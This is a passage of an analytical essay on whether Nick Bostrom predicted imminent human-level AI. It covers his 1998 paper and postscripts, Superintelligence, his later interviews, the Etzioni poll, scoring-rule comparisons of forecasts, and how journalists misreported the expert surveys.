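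Two expectations in the same chapter of *Superintelligence* can also be checked, and they err in different directions. Progress in Go was faster than Bostrom expected. On language, he reported a common view that human-level understanding was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general intelligence itself. He wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood already have an AI that could do everything else people can do, or be "a very short step" from one.

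Language models could discuss almost any subject in fluent prose by 2023, yet in October 2025 the best agent still failed 97.5 per cent of the freelance projects. If those models understood language at an adult level, the remaining step was longer than the phrase suggests, which is some evidence for Bostrom's general point that real-world tasks are harder than they look. But the models may not have understood language that well, or a few years may count as a short step in a forecast that runs to 2100. The best success rate rose to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months, which favours the second explanation.

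Experts have also placed some achievements much too late. According to Slate Star Codex, respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to take nearly fifty years to do original high-level mathematical research, but by mid-2026 an AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős.

All this should lower the probability that anyone now gives to HLMI arriving after 2100. The remaining reasons for a late date are mostly slow progress in robotics, a stall before AI becomes reliable enough to hold a job, and a decision to stop developing it. Whether 10 per cent was too low on the evidence people had in 2014 is a separate question.

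### What an early arrival would show

A scoring rule can measure how much an early arrival of human-level AI would count against Bostrom's view. A forecaster's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, measured in nats. Higher scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of no HLMI by 2075 and another gives 20 per cent. If HLMI arrives by then, their log scores are ln 0.9 and ln 0.8, so the second does worse by about 0.12 nats. If it does not, their scores are ln 0.1 and ln 0.2, so the second does better by about 0.69 nats. If *p* is the true chance that HLMI arrives after 2075, the 20 per cent forecast scores better on average when 0.69*p* > 0.12(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above roughly 15 per cent. The forecasting panel's 20 per cent for 2100 would exceed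 that threshold, but the tournament experts' adjusted 8 per cent would not.

An early arrival is therefore weak evidence against the higher figure, because both forecasters thought it likely. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then be about 53 per cent confident in the one who said 10 per cent. After a late arrival, they should be 67 per cent confident in the one who said 20 per cent. It would take many similar forecasts to show that 20 per cent was too high.

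How much worse a forecast scores if human-level AI arrives early also depends on which earlier dates its extra late probability was taken from. The next table compares the scores of the two illustrative forecasts from the first section, which raised the probability of arrival after 2075 from 10 to 25 per cent, with the score of the combined survey medians.

| Forecast | HLMI by 2040 | HLMI 2040 to 2075 | After 2075, or never |
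|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date kept at 2040 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.92 |
| 50% date moved to about 2053 | −0.36 | 0 | +0.92 |

If HLMI arrives in 2030, the forecaster who took the extra probability from the years after 2040 loses nothing, while the one who also moved the 50 per cent date loses 0.36 nats. If Bostrom held something like the second forecast, as Muehlhauser's remark suggests, an arrival before 2040 would be stronger evidence against his 50 per cent date than against his view that the surveys put too little probability on late dates.

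## Whether Bostrom predicted imminent AI: his statements on dates and how they were reported

Bostrom did not predict imminent AI in 1998, in 2014 or in the interviews that followed the book. He said it could come soon and that people should start preparing regardless of when it might come. Since 2025 he has described it as near, without giving a date or a probability.

Reports about him tend to run together four claims:

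- Human-level AI or superintelligence is imminent.
- It could come soon, so nobody should rule that out.
- It is likely by mid-century.
- It deserves work now, whenever it comes.

The last claim can be true even if AI is a long way off. For example, someone in 2014 might think that making superintelligence safe will take 40 years of work, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2055. Even if the work started at once, it would end in 2054, and there would be almost an even chance that superintelligence came first, so this person would have good reason to hurry without thinking that AI is close.

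### The 1998 paper

Bostrom (1998) made his boldest early statement in the abstract of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he wrote in 1997. He outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033.

Bostrom started with hardware, estimating from the number of neurons and synapses in the brain and the rate at which they signal that it performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might then wait up to ten more years for machines of that power, making the latest date about 2034, close to the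 deadline in the abstract.

For software, Bostrom proposed copying the basic principles by which the brain learns. He thought neuroscientists might know enough about these principles in fifteen years, but called this "a wild guess". He also argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, because the machines would help build better ones.

Bostrom thought the hardware would likely exist by 2025, but wrote only that it was "not implausible" that the neuroscience would be ready. The original paper gives no overall probability for superintelligence by 2033.

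Bostrom later added four postscripts. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure on schedule, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also reported that simulating a brain in the detail planned by a new Swiss project would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times his own upper figure. At his doubling rates, computers would take roughly 8 to 12 years longer to reach that speed.

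Only the last postscript, from March 2008, includes a probability. Bostrom explained there that he chose the word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he gave "less than a 50% probability" to superintelligence by 2033. The paper therefore argues that AI could come soon, if "soon" can mean within 35 years. But readers had the abstract without this explanation for ten years, and on its own the abstract reads much more like a forecast that superintelligence is likely by 2033.

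### The book and the interviews that followed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close, or that anyone could predict its date with any precision. Russell and Dafoe quoted this against people who thought his case depended on imminent AI. The closest he came to saying that HLMI was likely by mid-century was to give it a "fairly sizeable chance", and his view that the survey put too little probability on late dates made even that more cautious.

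Muehlhauser made the case for early work most directly in a World Economic Forum article of December 2014. He wrote that he and Bostrom wanted more research on the risks because they expected that making smarter-than-human AI safe would itself take several decades of research and coordination, a task they compared to managing climate change. Their reason was not a belief that HLMI would probably arrive in the next two decades. On Muehlhauser's account, Bostrom thought in 2014 that HLMI would probably not exist by 2034. This fits what Bostrom had written in 2008 about 2033, though that statement concerned superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than HLMI.

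Khatchadourian (2015) observed in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, that Bostrom "rarely makes concrete predictions". But Bostrom told him it was "not a ridiculous prospect" that human-level AI might arrive in the lifetime of people then alive. A child born in 2015 could live past 2100, so this is a very weak form of the claim that AI could come soon.

Bostrom's worries about warning time explain more of his urgency. He feared that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one. He also told Khatchadourian that the brains of a "village idiot" and a scientific genius are almost identical, so researchers might progress slowly without alarming anyone until they were one step from radical superintelligence. If so, people can't safely wait until AI looks close to start working on control. At the Royal Society that year, an attendee objected that nobody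 would be able to contain AI. Bostrom replied that he was frustrated with people who thought control was hopeless and with people who thought it would happen automatically, because both views implied that no effort was needed now.

### Since 2025

By 2025 Bostrom was describing AI as already under way. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reported that he told the *London Standard* "It's all happening now" and said that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI. He also said that year that one cannot be confident AGI will not arrive within a year or two.

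This is a much stronger claim about what could happen soon than any he made in 2014, but it is still not a prediction that AI is imminent. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of AGI within two years thinks it probably won't arrive by then, but cannot be confident of that. Bostrom also told the *Standard* that civilisation might destroy itself before it could try superintelligence. The survey's no-disruption condition excluded that kind of event.

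In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, online by early February 2026, Bostrom said that superintelligence was "now near enough" to concern the present generation. He expected rapid developments, but he discussed short timelines conditionally, with an "if". He also said he had changed his mind about how long AI would be roughly human-level and able to hold a conversation, a period that has turned out to last at least several years. This is some evidence against a very quick step to superintelligence, though AI that can converse may not be able to do most people's jobs, which HLMI must be able to do.

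Bostrom's working paper from the same year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), contains many dates that readers could easily mistake for forecasts. He asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive, weighing the risk of catastrophe against the deaths that advanced medicine might prevent. He assumes that AGI becomes available in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. In one example, AGI is five years away by default, and the best launch time under certain values and risks is after 1.3 years. This is a recommendation to speed up and implies nothing about when AGI will actually arrive.

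The choice of scenarios is weak evidence about what he now finds plausible. The longest ends in 2046, well before the dates he was defending in 2014, although he does mention that AGI could take several decades. In May 2026 he also discussed timelines with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. The programme notes for The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026) list a segment of about two minutes called "Next year vs. next five years". The heading suggests that the question was now about the next few years, but it doesn't show how he answered.

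Bostrom's view has clearly moved towards earlier dates, but it is hard to measure how far, because the only numerical probability he gives in these statements is from 2008. He could still believe there is more than a 10 per cent chance of no HLMI by 2100. Ord's forecast combines a real chance of AI very soon with a chance that large of no HLMI by 2100. But Bostrom wrote his two sentences in 2014 about a 2013 survey, and anyone who quotes them as his present forecast is ignoring what he has said since.

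### The ticking bomb

The most quoted lines in *Superintelligence* come near the end, in a passage mostly about how unprepared people are for a possible intelligence explosion, or runaway improvement in AI. Bostrom compares people in this situation to "small children playing with a bomb". He complains that our conduct is immature compared with the power of the plaything, and expects people to remain unprepared for superintelligence for many years. He then adds that "we have little idea when the detonation will occur", though anyone who listens closely can hear "a faint ticking sound".

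Khatchadourian and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* both quote the beginning and end of the passage but leave out the middle. The BioEdge article opens by asking whether you will live long enough for a superintelligent AI to enslave you, and reports that Bostrom has often made headlines "with predictions that you might". "You might" expresses only a possibility, but next to the word "predictions" and a ticking bomb, it sounds like a forecast that this will happen soon.

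In the same sentence as the ticking bomb, Bostrom says we have little idea how much time is left. Readers who hear a countdown are right that the ticking implies a running timer, but they overlook that statement.

Brundage made a related complaint in 2015, writing that numerous op-eds had tried to debunk fears about AI by pointing to the limitations of existing systems. He said they missed a key point of the book, that safety research is worth doing today even though highly intelligent AI may be "decades or more" away. Pointing to those limitations was a good reply to anyone who thought superintelligence was imminent, but it did little to weaken Bostrom's argument.

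### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used a poll to argue that experts did not share Bostrom's fears. That March the field's main professional association, the AAAI, had asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "we will achieve Superintelligence". The question took its definition from Bostrom's 1998 paper, though it credited his book. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 people who replied:

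| Answer | Share of replies | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Fifty-four of the 193 fellows asked (28 per cent) chose "more than 25 years", though AI Impacts' opening sentence makes it sound as if 67 per cent of them did.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. According to Dafoe and Russell, he called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that most of the fellows did not consider superintelligence a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had never asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. Müller and Bostrom asked about consequences, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence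 (HLMI) would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

The poll does not contradict the dates in the book either. "More than 25 years" meant after March 2041. The TOP100 group, which most resembles the AAAI fellows, gave 2050 as its median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI alone. Someone with that view who had to pick one answer about superintelligence would pick "more than 25 years". The combined date of 2040 is closer to Etzioni's cut-off, but those respondents typically gave only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, so most of them should have picked the same answer.

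The AAAI fellows seem more sceptical in one respect, since a quarter of them said "never", whereas only seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, about 4 per cent, ticked "never" for their 50 per cent date. The fellows were asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than HLMI, and this may explain part of the gap. Even so, their "never" answers support Bostrom's complaint that respondents to the earlier survey gave too little probability to late dates. If his own dates were as late as Muehlhauser suggested, he would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", as most of Etzioni's respondents did.

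Etzioni and Bostrom therefore agreed that superintelligence was not imminent, but disagreed about whether something more than 25 years away was worth working on now. Etzioni had told Khatchadourian in 2015 that much of the dispute was about time scale, and that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Dafoe and Russell replied that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

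They also warned against treating expert doubt as a guarantee. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote can't show how often experts are wrong in this way, but it does show that Rutherford's eminence did not make his denial reliable. In a November 2016 response, Etzioni still disagreed about many details but accepted that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work.

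### One survey, several dates

The magazine *Reason* misreported the expert survey's probabilities as shares of respondents. Its review, *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, stated that about 10 per cent of AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years, 50 per cent by mid-century and nearly all by the century's end. A shorter version left out the 50 per cent figure. In the survey, 10, 50 and 90 per cent were probabilities that each respondent assigned.

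Readers in the online thread about the review disagreed over how much the mistake mattered, because the first figure was also roughly right as a share. The middle figure can also be right as a share. If "think" means "consider more likely than not", half of the TOP100 researchers who named a year thought HLMI would exist by 2050.

The last figure depends much more on what "think" means. At least 28 of the 170 respondents would not give HLMI a 90 per cent chance by any date, so at most 84 per cent could have been 90 per cent sure that it would arrive by 2100. "Nearly all" could be right only if "think" means something weaker than that. The phrase also hides the uncertainty that interested Bostrom, because readers will assume that only a few respondents had doubts, when the typical respondent had them too.

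Other writers took different dates from the same survey. Khatchadourian reported an even chance by 2050, the TOP100 median. Alex, who profiled Bostrom in 2014 for the Soho House clubs' magazine, wrote that the experts thought human-level AI could well arrive within fifty to sixty years. That is 2064 to 2074, close to the survey's 90 per cent date. Reprinting the profile a decade later, Alex misremembered the experts' dates as Bostrom's own and recalled them as reassuringly distant. Bostrom's own 90 per cent date was later than the experts'.

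### Where the picture came from

Bostrom's own writing gave people some reason to think he was predicting early AI. The website Boys Who Cried AI lists the 1998 abstract as a still-open prediction of superhuman AI by 2033, on the grounds that it has entered public discussion as a dated forecast. The site quotes the abstract with "[i.e. this]" before "century", words Bostrom added in the 2008 postscript, where he explained that he had not meant to make such a forecast.

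Bostrom's expectation of a short step from HLMI to superintelligence also encourages the mistaken belief that he predicted imminent AI. Readers can easily confuse a fast change with one that will start soon, and the *Reason* review, which describes the final leap as taking "days, hours, or even seconds", does little to distinguish the two. The book's tone adds to the confusion. Khatchadourian found "moments of messianic urgency" in it, and Bostrom calls reducing the danger "the essential task of our age".

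Some reviewers made Bostrom's claims sound firmer than they were. First Things' *Toward Dystopia* describes the book's subject as forms of AI "likely to appear in coming decades", which is stronger than Bostrom's "a fairly sizeable chance". In *AI Magazine*, *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?* objects to the end-of-civilisation effects that Bostrom "so confidently predicts". That objection is about how bad the consequences would be and doesn't depend on any view about dates.

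These examples are too few to show how common the picture was. Brundage wrote of numerous misguided op-eds but cited two, and neither Etzioni nor his critics counted the misleading reports they agreed existed. None of the writers here claims that Bostrom expected AI within a few years. They exaggerate how sure he was more often than how soon he expected AI.
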